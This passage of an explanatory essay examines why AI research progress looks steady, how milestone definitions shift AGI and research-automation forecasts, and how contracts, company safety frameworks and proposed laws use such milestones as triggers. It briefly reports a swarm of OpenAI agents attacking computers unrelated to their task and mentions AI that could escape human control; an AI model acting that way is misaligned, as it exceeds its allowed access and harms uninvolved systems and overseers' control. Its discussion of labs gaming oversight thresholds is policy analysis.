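AI may have taken over work that wasn't slowing research down, so by Amdahl's law the remaining human steps limit the pace. Or the lab may have too few chips, so the experiments that agents write wait in a queue.

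Another possibility is that AI is making researchers much more productive, but progress has become harder. Suppose that keeping the same pace takes 50% more research effort each year, and the lab's staff grows by only 20%. AI then has to make everyone 25% more productive each year to keep progress steady, because 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. After three years, AI would be nearly doubling the staff's output, but the capability index would still be a straight line, because progress would have slowed without AI. Cotra reasons similarly about Anthropic, where she thinks AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new, faster pace.

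Research also takes time to produce results. If an agent discovers a method in August, developers have to use it in the next training run, which can take three months or more, and then test the model. Much of the automation in Anthropic's index is so recent that it would hardly have affected the models available by then.

These explanations have different implications. If people's decisions are the bottleneck, progress could jump once AI learns to make them. If the bottleneck is chips, the lab's next data centre matters more for progress than its next model. If AI is only just keeping up with harder problems, the lab already depends on it heavily, but nobody could tell this from the capability index.

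The most useful measurement would be a randomized trial inside an AI lab. The lab would choose a large set of similar research projects and randomly give some of them last year's AI while the rest kept the current system. It would also give some projects, chosen at random, twice as many chips. After a few months, it would compare how much computing power each project's discoveries saved. The trial would help test the competing explanations because they predict different results.

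| Why the pace is steady | Projects with last year's AI | Projects with twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| People's decisions hold up the work | Hardly slower | Hardly faster |
| Experiments wait for chips | Hardly slower | Much faster |
| Progress has become harder | Clearly slower | Somewhat faster |
| Discoveries haven't reached finished models yet | Clearly slower | Somewhat faster |

The last two rows look the same, but the lab could tell them apart by waiting. If the cause is delay, the capability index should start to rise faster within a year or so. If progress has become harder, the index should continue on its previous trend.

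Using last year's AI would partly avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, since researchers who would refuse to work without AI might accept an older model. The lab would have to fix each project's share of chips in advance. Otherwise, teams with better AI would finish their code first and take chips from the others, and the trial would exaggerate how much AI helps the lab as a whole. The trial would also need many projects, because a few big discoveries account for much of the progress in any field. The lab would have to deliberately slow some of its own research, a large sacrifice for a company racing its competitors.

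Without a trial, the next best option is to publish measures of labour, computing power and progress for the same period, so that outsiders can see which of them changed. Anthropic has started by reporting how it divided its computing power during one week in July, and it calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. METR saw much more than this breakdown and found no obvious bottleneck that would keep Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part other researchers would most need to work out why Google DeepMind's figures look so different.

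## How the choice of milestone changes a forecast

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked some when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

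The forecast date for machines being able to do every job was 69 years later than the date for every task. It should have been no later, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them.

Grace and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gap either, but they noted differences in how they had asked the questions. The researchers who got the occupations question first had to estimate when machines could replace particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons. This may have reminded them of everything a surgeon does besides operating. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The form of the answer also mattered. Some researchers gave the year by which an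 event would reach a given probability, while others gave the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates.

In the previous round (2022), the dates were 2060 and 2164. A year of surprisingly fast progress, including the launch of ChatGPT, moved the forecasts by 13 and 48 years, but the gap between the two questions' dates was still larger than either shift. The dates are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated its pace.

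### Two questions about AGI

The forecasting site Metaculus tries to avoid this confusion by specifying what would count. Its questions about the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI each list four criteria that a single system must meet.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot award | Pass a longer, adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio |
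| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with ambiguous pronouns | Score highly on MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects |
| Maths or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT maths from images of the pages | Score highly on APPS, a set of programming problems |
| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from the instructions |
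| Median forecast, July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The median is the date by which forecasters think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The stricter criteria move that date just over three years later.

On Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median forecast of 11 December 2026 in December 2024, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 4 April 2030 in February 2025. Over the next year and a half, AI improved faster than almost everyone expected, yet the first median moved about nine months later and the second about seven. This is probably because many forecasters are waiting for somebody to run a strange set of tests that no lab has much reason to run.

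People also disagree about how much of the weaker question remains. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four criteria as met in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the maths, leaving only the Atari game. These are three different models, but a newer one could surely repeat what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did. The Turing test is more doubtful, because Metaculus's administrators have said they want an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and fooling people in casual conversation may not be enough. An AI that can solve the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 could quite possibly manage the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, but this would need to be tested.

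The forecasting question on weakly general AI can be settled without anyone testing a system. Its rules, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, accept a "confident credible statement" from a developer that its system could meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author take a vote. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows that the stronger question can be settled in the same ways. The official date is the day someone first described the system in public, so a panel could decide in 2028 that weakly general AI had arrived in 2026.

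### Yes, but nothing happened

Suppose a developer announces next spring that its latest model has met the weaker criteria. The question resolves "yes", and forecasters who predicted 2027 score well. But some of them may have chosen that year because they expected AI to replace office workers by then, and a model can meet the criteria, which include exploring 24 rooms of an old video game, without replacing any office workers.

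Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* explains that when people want to know something hard to measure, such as whether AI can practise law, they substitute something easy to measure, such as whether it can pass the bar exam. The substitute then turns out to be easier for AI than the real thing. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory or reliability that a lawyer needs. Fluke successes are another problem. A program called Racter published a book in 1984, but it was a novelty full of passages about jackals and crows, and it didn't help predict when AI would write a good novel.

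The stronger Metaculus question avoids some of this, because a robot that can build an intricate model has obvious uses. But the question could still resolve without much changing. According to an analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki, a system might pass every test and still be unable to work independently enough to replace people. A market on the betting site Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is at 76%. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is nearly worthless, but the market's creator reasonably worried that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities for itself might still qualify.

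Questions about real work can fail in the opposite way, where the world changes but the question never resolves. Second Thoughts considered tracking the share of open requests on public software projects that AI could handle. But AI would complete the requests it could handle, leaving open only those it couldn't, so the share would stay close to zero however good AI became. Of about ten candidates the article considered, only two seemed to have no such flaw: getting top marks in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. AI has since solved far harder problems than the Putnam's, but that is very little evidence of whether it can do the laundry.

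### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasters of research automation have mostly used definitions that compare losing the human staff with losing the AI, rather than exam-style tests. Early in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability of full research automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He wrote for Redwood Research that recent models had beaten his expectations several times in a row, especially on large software projects.

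His more exact figures were 30% for parity, when AI matters more to the research than people do, and about 26% for his stricter 5% line. This small change of definition made a difference of about four percentage points, much less than the new evidence did.

A bigger change in the definition moved the forecast more. Greenblatt's median was early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to maintain and improve the AI industry and win wars, including mining, factories and military strategy. For comparison, he cited Cotra's medians of early 2030 for AI research and mid-2032 for AI production, which doesn't include winning wars.

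Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that AI would probably reach adequacy in research, where it can just about keep going by itself, within a couple of years. She thought parity could follow a couple of years after that, and supremacy, where people only get in the way, within another year.

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project gave several reasons, including faster growth in the length of tasks that models could complete. But Kokotajlo had also changed the requirement. He had thought an automated coder would have to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year. If task length doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings the date forward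 by about six months. Perhaps a third of his revision therefore came from this lower requirement, though he lowered it because a new model had impressed him.

In August the AI Futures Project barely changed its dates but clarified what they meant. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the group had never been very clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. From then on, the group assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed. Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo on every technical question but expected a treaty to pause development in 2027 could therefore give a date ten years later than his.

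METR then found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The forecasting models used by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by as much as METR's figures implied. In August, Kokotajlo had thought a superhuman AI researcher, one that makes human researchers obsolete, was as likely as not to arrive before 2029. By 10 November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, everyone in the group expected it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

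This date came from several methods, whose results differed by more than a year even though they forecast the same event. Extending the recent growth in the speedup that Anthropic's staff report gave mid-2028. Extending the rise in Anthropic's automation index gave late 2027. The full model, limited to runs that matched METR's estimate for November, gave February 2027.

By comparison, the public forecasters on Metaculus had recently expected weakly general AI in September 2027. One of the tests for weakly general AI is playing an Atari game from 1984, which an AI that could replace the world's best researchers could surely do. Some of the conflict between the forecasts reflects real disagreement, and the Metaculus forecasts were four months older. But the comparison also supports the suspicion that the Metaculus date partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to get around to running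 the tests.

### When a definition doubles the wait

Cotra's claim that changing the definition can double or triple a short forecast is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a demanding milestone always comes three years after an easy one. The table shows how much longer the wait is for the demanding milestone.

| Years until the easy milestone | Years until the demanding one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 | 1.1 |
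| 10 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

When AGI seemed 30 years away, two people could use different definitions and barely notice. The choice of definition matters more when the forecasts are shorter. Counting from early 2026, Cotra expected AI to reach her threshold of adequacy in about two years, parity in four and supremacy in five. Somebody could reasonably describe any of the three as automated AI research, but the wait for supremacy is two and a half times as long as the wait for adequacy.

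The table assumes that the gap stays at three years, but the gap may shrink too. Greenblatt thinks that if research parity arrives early, the later milestones will probably follow faster. He also warns against calculating gaps by subtracting one median from another. His medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything are about three and a half years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, he expects a gap of only about 1.75 years.

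Part of the reason is that a delay to an early milestone also delays every later one. Suppose two consecutive stages each take 1, 2 or 6 years, independently and with equal probability. The median for each stage is 2 years, but the median of the nine equally likely totals (2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12) is 7. Subtracting 2 from 7 suggests that the second stage takes 5 years, but it has a two-in-three chance of taking 2 or less. Anyone who reads "parity in 2031, everything else in 2034" as a schedule will expect too much time between the two.

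If automated research sets off an intelligence explosion, all the later milestones would arrive close together, and a forecaster's choice among them would have little of the effect Cotra describes. For example, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Without an intelligence explosion, the milestones could be decades apart.

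People who disagree about an intelligence explosion also disagree about how much definitions matter. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research group Forethought, took METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate its own research. He took it as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still hold it back.

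Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think the delay will come after AI has mastered research, when it needs data from fields such as medicine or management. METR's report covers only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

Tadepalli also disputes the facts about research, which a better definition would not settle. If Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, as would be sensible, AI's own contribution would be smaller than METR estimated. Tadepalli cites an OpenAI survey in which the typical researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies people work only about 1.3 times as fast, far below the twelvefold gain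 that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

The word "superintelligence" makes these arguments harder to follow. Tadepalli uses it for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses it both for that and for AI that can take over only AI research. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he and Tadepalli could appear to disagree about "superintelligence in 2027" and both be right. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean by their "timelines", from the development of a particular system to the death of everyone on Earth.

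### Do forecasters of automated research agree more?

The table compares what happens to a forecast when the event, the forecaster or the date of the forecast changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | Forecasts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, or every occupation | Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
| Weaker or stronger AGI question | Metaculus, July 2026 | September 2027 and November 2030 | About 3 years |
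| Parity in research, or in the whole AI industry and war | Greenblatt, early 2026 | Early 2031 and late 2034 | Nearly 4 years |
| Cotra or Greenblatt | Parity in research | Early 2030 and early 2031 | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo or Lifland | Automated coder, April 2026 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | About 2 years |
| Before or after the April update | Lifland on the automated coder | Early 2032 and mid-2030 | About 1.5 years |

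In these examples, the forecast dates vary more between milestones than between forecasters. Changing the milestone can even reverse which forecaster expects the earlier date. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, Greenblatt said he expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but expected AI that beats top experts to arrive later than Lifland did.

The agreement about research automation may not extend beyond the forecasters in the table, who know one another and share much of their evidence. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he estimated how quickly AI's help with coding was growing, and Cotra thanked all three of them for comments or help on her November post about METR's findings. When METR's report came out, several of them changed their views in the same direction within days. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the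 same agreement among strangers would be. The weaker Metaculus question had about 1,800 forecasters, but nobody has put a research-automation question with a comparable definition to a crowd of that size and published the result alongside these dates.

A small group may still be the better guide. In Todd's comparison, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if given six to 18 months. People close to the research evidently knew something that good general forecasters didn't. That is a reason to take the AI Futures Project seriously, though a group that moves its date by a year or more after a single report could easily have to move it back.

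Forecasts of research automation are also harder to resolve than the Metaculus questions. If the leading company still employs thousands of researchers at the end of 2027, Lifland can argue that it could have managed without them, and Tadepalli can disagree.

Forecasters could use a panel of judges, as Metaculus does, but name the judges in advance and give them the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. They could also tie a question to a published number, for example by asking when Anthropic will rate half of its research tasks at level 5, full autonomy. Anyone could check the answer, but the question would have the same weakness as the Atari game, because a company could reach the number without its research going any faster.

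## AGI and research automation as triggers in contracts, company rules and law

Forecasters who disagree about whether AI has passed a milestone can let a panel decide, and those who are wrong lose little. When a contract or law depends on the answer, someone can lose money or freedom. OpenAI and Microsoft used AGI as a contract trigger for nearly seven years and then dropped it. Companies and legislators are now trying research automation as a trigger instead.

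### OpenAI's promises about AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost of computing. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. At first, the only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, so the board would have had to judge whether the company's AI outperformed people at most economically valuable work, knowing that a yes would end its biggest investor's commercial rights. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies later changed these terms.

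In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a firmer definition, under which AGI would be achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion threshold made some sense as a contract term because it protected the investors' returns, but it is a silly definition of intelligence, for the reason Gary Marcus gave about iPhones. It also left room for dispute, because whether a system is *able* to generate $100 billion is a forecast, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposing incentives in making it. The trigger was useless as a warning to anyone else, since an AI that could earn that much would probably have changed the economy already.

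In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. This was an improvement, because OpenAI could no longer end these rights just by announcing AGI. But the companies had never published the contract's definition of AGI, which they said in February 2026 hadn't changed, so outsiders still didn't know what the panel would be verifying. Given how much experts disagree about AGI, the verdict might have depended mostly on who sat on the panel.

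On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with fixed dates. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI may also sell all its services through any cloud provider, as Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Willison took the new wording to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Greg Brockman has since confirmed this. Four months after the change, Brockman made remarks about AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that Microsoft's lawyers would have had to take seriously under the old terms.

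OpenAI's 2018 charter contains another trigger. The company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical case would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Because this trigger depends on a forecast, it takes effect before AGI exists. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is ahead, how close it is and whether its values are compatible, and it could lose much of its business if it decides the conditions are met. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, but the two companies kept competing.

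### What legislators define instead

Legislators have rarely made anything depend on AGI. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but a committee can start work without defining the term. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in a 2025 bill, which defined "artificial superintelligence" as a system that would work by itself for long periods on broad goals, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. The definition requires only human-level performance on those tasks, so most researchers would call such a system AGI with a dangerous extra ability. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so any statute that uses the term will need its own definition.

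The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models rather than AGI. These models can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, which is a much lower bar than matching people. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

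A company knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts, so this trigger comes early, and a regulator can check it against records of chips and electricity. But computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In their work on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues used an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. At that rate, about 15 months after a model is trained at the threshold, a company could train an equally capable one with a tenth of the computing, and the presumption wouldn't cover it.

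The Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that labs use frontier models internally before releasing them, so rules tied to public release don't address the risks of automated research. A lab could in theory automate all its research with a model it never releases.

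American legislators have also preferred measurable criteria. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In Congress, the July draft of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defined catastrophic risk partly by scale. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A court can apply these thresholds without deciding whether a machine is intelligent. The definition also requires the risk to be foreseeable, which is harder to judge beforehand.

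### Thresholds in the companies' own rules

Leading companies have attached duties to research automation in their safety frameworks, the published rules that tie levels of capability to safeguards. The table shows the thresholds three of these companies set in 2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Strong security at the lower level; at the higher one, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
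| Anthropic | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate in a single year | Security that rises with each level, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misaligned AI |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Can fully automate any Google team working on AI, at similar cost | Security against theft of the model that rises with each level |

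The higher thresholds are far apart. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to double, while OpenAI's second test requires it to be five times as fast. A lab whose progress tripled would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic has since reorganised its policy around regular risk reports, but it still treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a danger threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic was just short of a doubling, with a range that included values above and below it, so even investigators with inside access couldn't say whether the company had reached the threshold. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the previous year and a half, whereas Anthropic's 2025 threshold used the average from 2018 to 2024. If progress had already sped up by 2025, Anthropic could have passed that threshold without doubling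 its more recent pace.

Google DeepMind's lower threshold has a different weakness. The word "substantially" could mean 20% faster or twice as fast, and Google decides which. The company placed Gemini 4 Argon below both of its thresholds for machine learning research, but a reader can't tell how large a speed-up would have reached the lower one.

A company also has a reason to describe a system as more capable in its publicity than in its security assessments. OpenAI gets publicity from announcing an "automated research intern", but it takes on costly security duties if it concludes that its AI is as useful as a mid-career engineer. An intern is presumably less useful than such an engineer, but an AI that completes several days of research work in one go may be closer to the engineer than a human intern is, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily check.

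OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures on how much their staff use AI and how much work it does, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has said what values would lead it to limit anything. One reason may be that good thresholds are hard to set. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion people are worried about.

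Most of the safeguards in the table wouldn't slow research. Better security stops a rival or a foreign government from stealing a model that can do research, but the lab can still use the model. Only OpenAI's higher threshold requires development to stop, and OpenAI can rewrite its own framework.

### The bills in Congress

A law could remove that option. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

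Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes a supporter of the July version who praised it for covering only companies that invest heavily in AI research and development. Spending is easy to check against a company's accounts, but it only shows whether the company can afford to automate research, not whether it has done so.

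Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That approval would come too late if the model had already spent months building its successor.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, deals with research automation directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, could make companies set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into developing models. It could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

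The SAFE AI Act doesn't set the limit, so nobody has to agree now whether full automation means a 5% or a 25% slowdown without staff. CAISI could set the limit later and adjust it as the technology changes. But that postpones the argument, and whoever runs CAISI would face heavy pressure from companies that want the limit to be harder to reach.

Most of the Act's measures wouldn't start until 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it on the first day of 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they're right, the measures would come too late. On Ryan Greenblatt's slower forecast from early 2026, they would probably be in time.

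Under the legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Jacobs describes this power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It suits a model that has broken into someone's computers, but it would be much harder to apply to a lab whose research is going unusually well and has caused no incident.

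A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only gather information, by directing CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Any rule that sets a limit will need data of this kind. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to the July letter from AI company employees about pacing automated AI development. IFP, a think tank, wants the US and China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

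### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a trigger that doesn't depend on how much research AI has automated. He argued that companies had to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks. Democratic countries would then agree on limits, and the US would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He put the evaluators first because he thought limits on the pace of AI would mean little unless somebody could check that they were being followed.

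On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After a company trains a significantly more capable frontier model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the next one. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

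Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies, probably rightly, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals that much time to gain on it. In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer delay in *How to pace the US frontier*, its list of ideas for regulation. It suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

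The effect of a wait depends on how often better models arrive. Suppose a lab produces one every 90 days.

| Wait | Share of the time between models, one every 90 days | One every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 16% | 47% |
| 60 days (lower end of Amodei's range) | 67% | Two models behind |
| 90 days (upper end) | One model behind | Three models behind |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | Three models behind | Nine models behind |

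The rule becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, without anyone having to decide whether an intelligence explosion has begun. The AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt that one is coming might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to restrict little.

Somebody still has to decide which models are "significantly more capable". A lab could release ten small upgrades, each too modest to count, instead of one large one. It could also describe capabilities work as safety research. Anthropic's voluntary rule lets staff use a new model immediately for safety and security research, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, and plenty of research could pass as either safety or capabilities work. For example, an experiment on why a model ignores instructions might make the model both safer and more useful.

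Amodei's critics also object to who is making the proposal. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A rule that slows every company equally hurts the leader less than its rivals. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

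The November essay asks for much more than Hashim found in that draft. According to Parekh's summary, it would let testers block internal training as well as releases, and let models pass capability thresholds only with matching gains in safety and security. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says that federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice. The conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic set the length of the wait, but it doesn't show that waiting is a bad idea.

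### Stopping when nobody understands the work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a trigger based on human understanding rather than AI capabilities. An auditor would check whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, and development would stop if they didn't.

The paper warns that AI may produce more work than experts have time to read, long before the work becomes too difficult for them to follow. It quotes an Anthropic employee who said "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". It also describes a randomised experiment in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well and, on average, weren't much faster. Anthropic counts AI as leading a task when a person supervises and approves the results, but that person can approve them without understanding them.

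In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would pick a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the lab trains its models. The people responsible would explain it in a meeting without help from AI, like a student defending a thesis. Each important part would need at least one person in the room who understood it. They would need a deep understanding of the design and of what the code does, and good familiarity with the findings. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that contribution, and anything that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. A unit that kept failing would lose its authority to release anything.

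Suppose a team has time to understand 10 contributions a week and its agents produce 50. If auditors choose at random, each audit has an 80% chance of picking a contribution nobody has studied. The team can lower that chance only by producing less or learning faster. The audit would therefore limit research to roughly the speed at which people can follow it, even well before research is fully automated.

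This may be too strict, since engineers have long relied on tools they don't fully understand, and a lab could lose months auditing safe code. It is also too lenient in one respect, because contributors would have to explain a trained model's behavior only as far as the industry generally understands it, and that understanding is limited. A team could pass every audit and still build a model whose goals nobody understood.

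### What happens to a metric once duties depend on it

The table sets out who controls each trigger and who would like to influence the answer.

| Trigger | Who decides | Who wants which answer | Can outsiders check? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Microsoft clause, October 2025 | OpenAI, then a panel | OpenAI yes, Microsoft no | No, the definition was secret | Not designed as a warning |
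| OpenAI's promise to help a rival | OpenAI | OpenAI no | No | Yes |
| EU computing threshold | The developer reports, the Commission can intervene | Developers no | A regulator can | Yes, but it's a rough guide |
| Companies' research thresholds | Each company | Companies no | Only with inside access | Yes at the lower levels |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI | Developers no | Government evaluators could | Perhaps not, given the 18 months |
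| Waiting period | Each company now, a regulator if it becomes law | Developers no | Only with inside access | Yes |
| Comprehension audit | Independent auditors | Labs want to pass | Auditors could | Yes |

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted opposite answers to whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so each would have checked the other. When a company measures its own research automation, nobody inside it has a similar reason to challenge the result. Executives may boast to investors about how much research they have automated, but once a duty depends on that figure, nearly everyone who produces it would prefer it to stay below the threshold that triggers the duty.

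A measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a law made a company halt when AI did half of its research tasks at level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, meaning with little or no human involvement. The company could have an employee click "approve" at the end of each task, which would drop every task to level 4 without slowing the research. It could also change how it counts tasks. If AI did 60 of 100 tasks at level 5, splitting each of the other 40 in two would lower AI's share to 60 of 140, or 43%.

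Compliance with limits on computing is harder to fake, but a company can move the work elsewhere. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* would make companies use at least 70% of their computing to run models for outside customers, leaving less for research. The AI Futures Project pointed out that a lab could have another company generate training data with the lab's models, count that as serving a customer, and take the data back. The group would therefore bar labs from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would protect whistleblowers who reported either practice.

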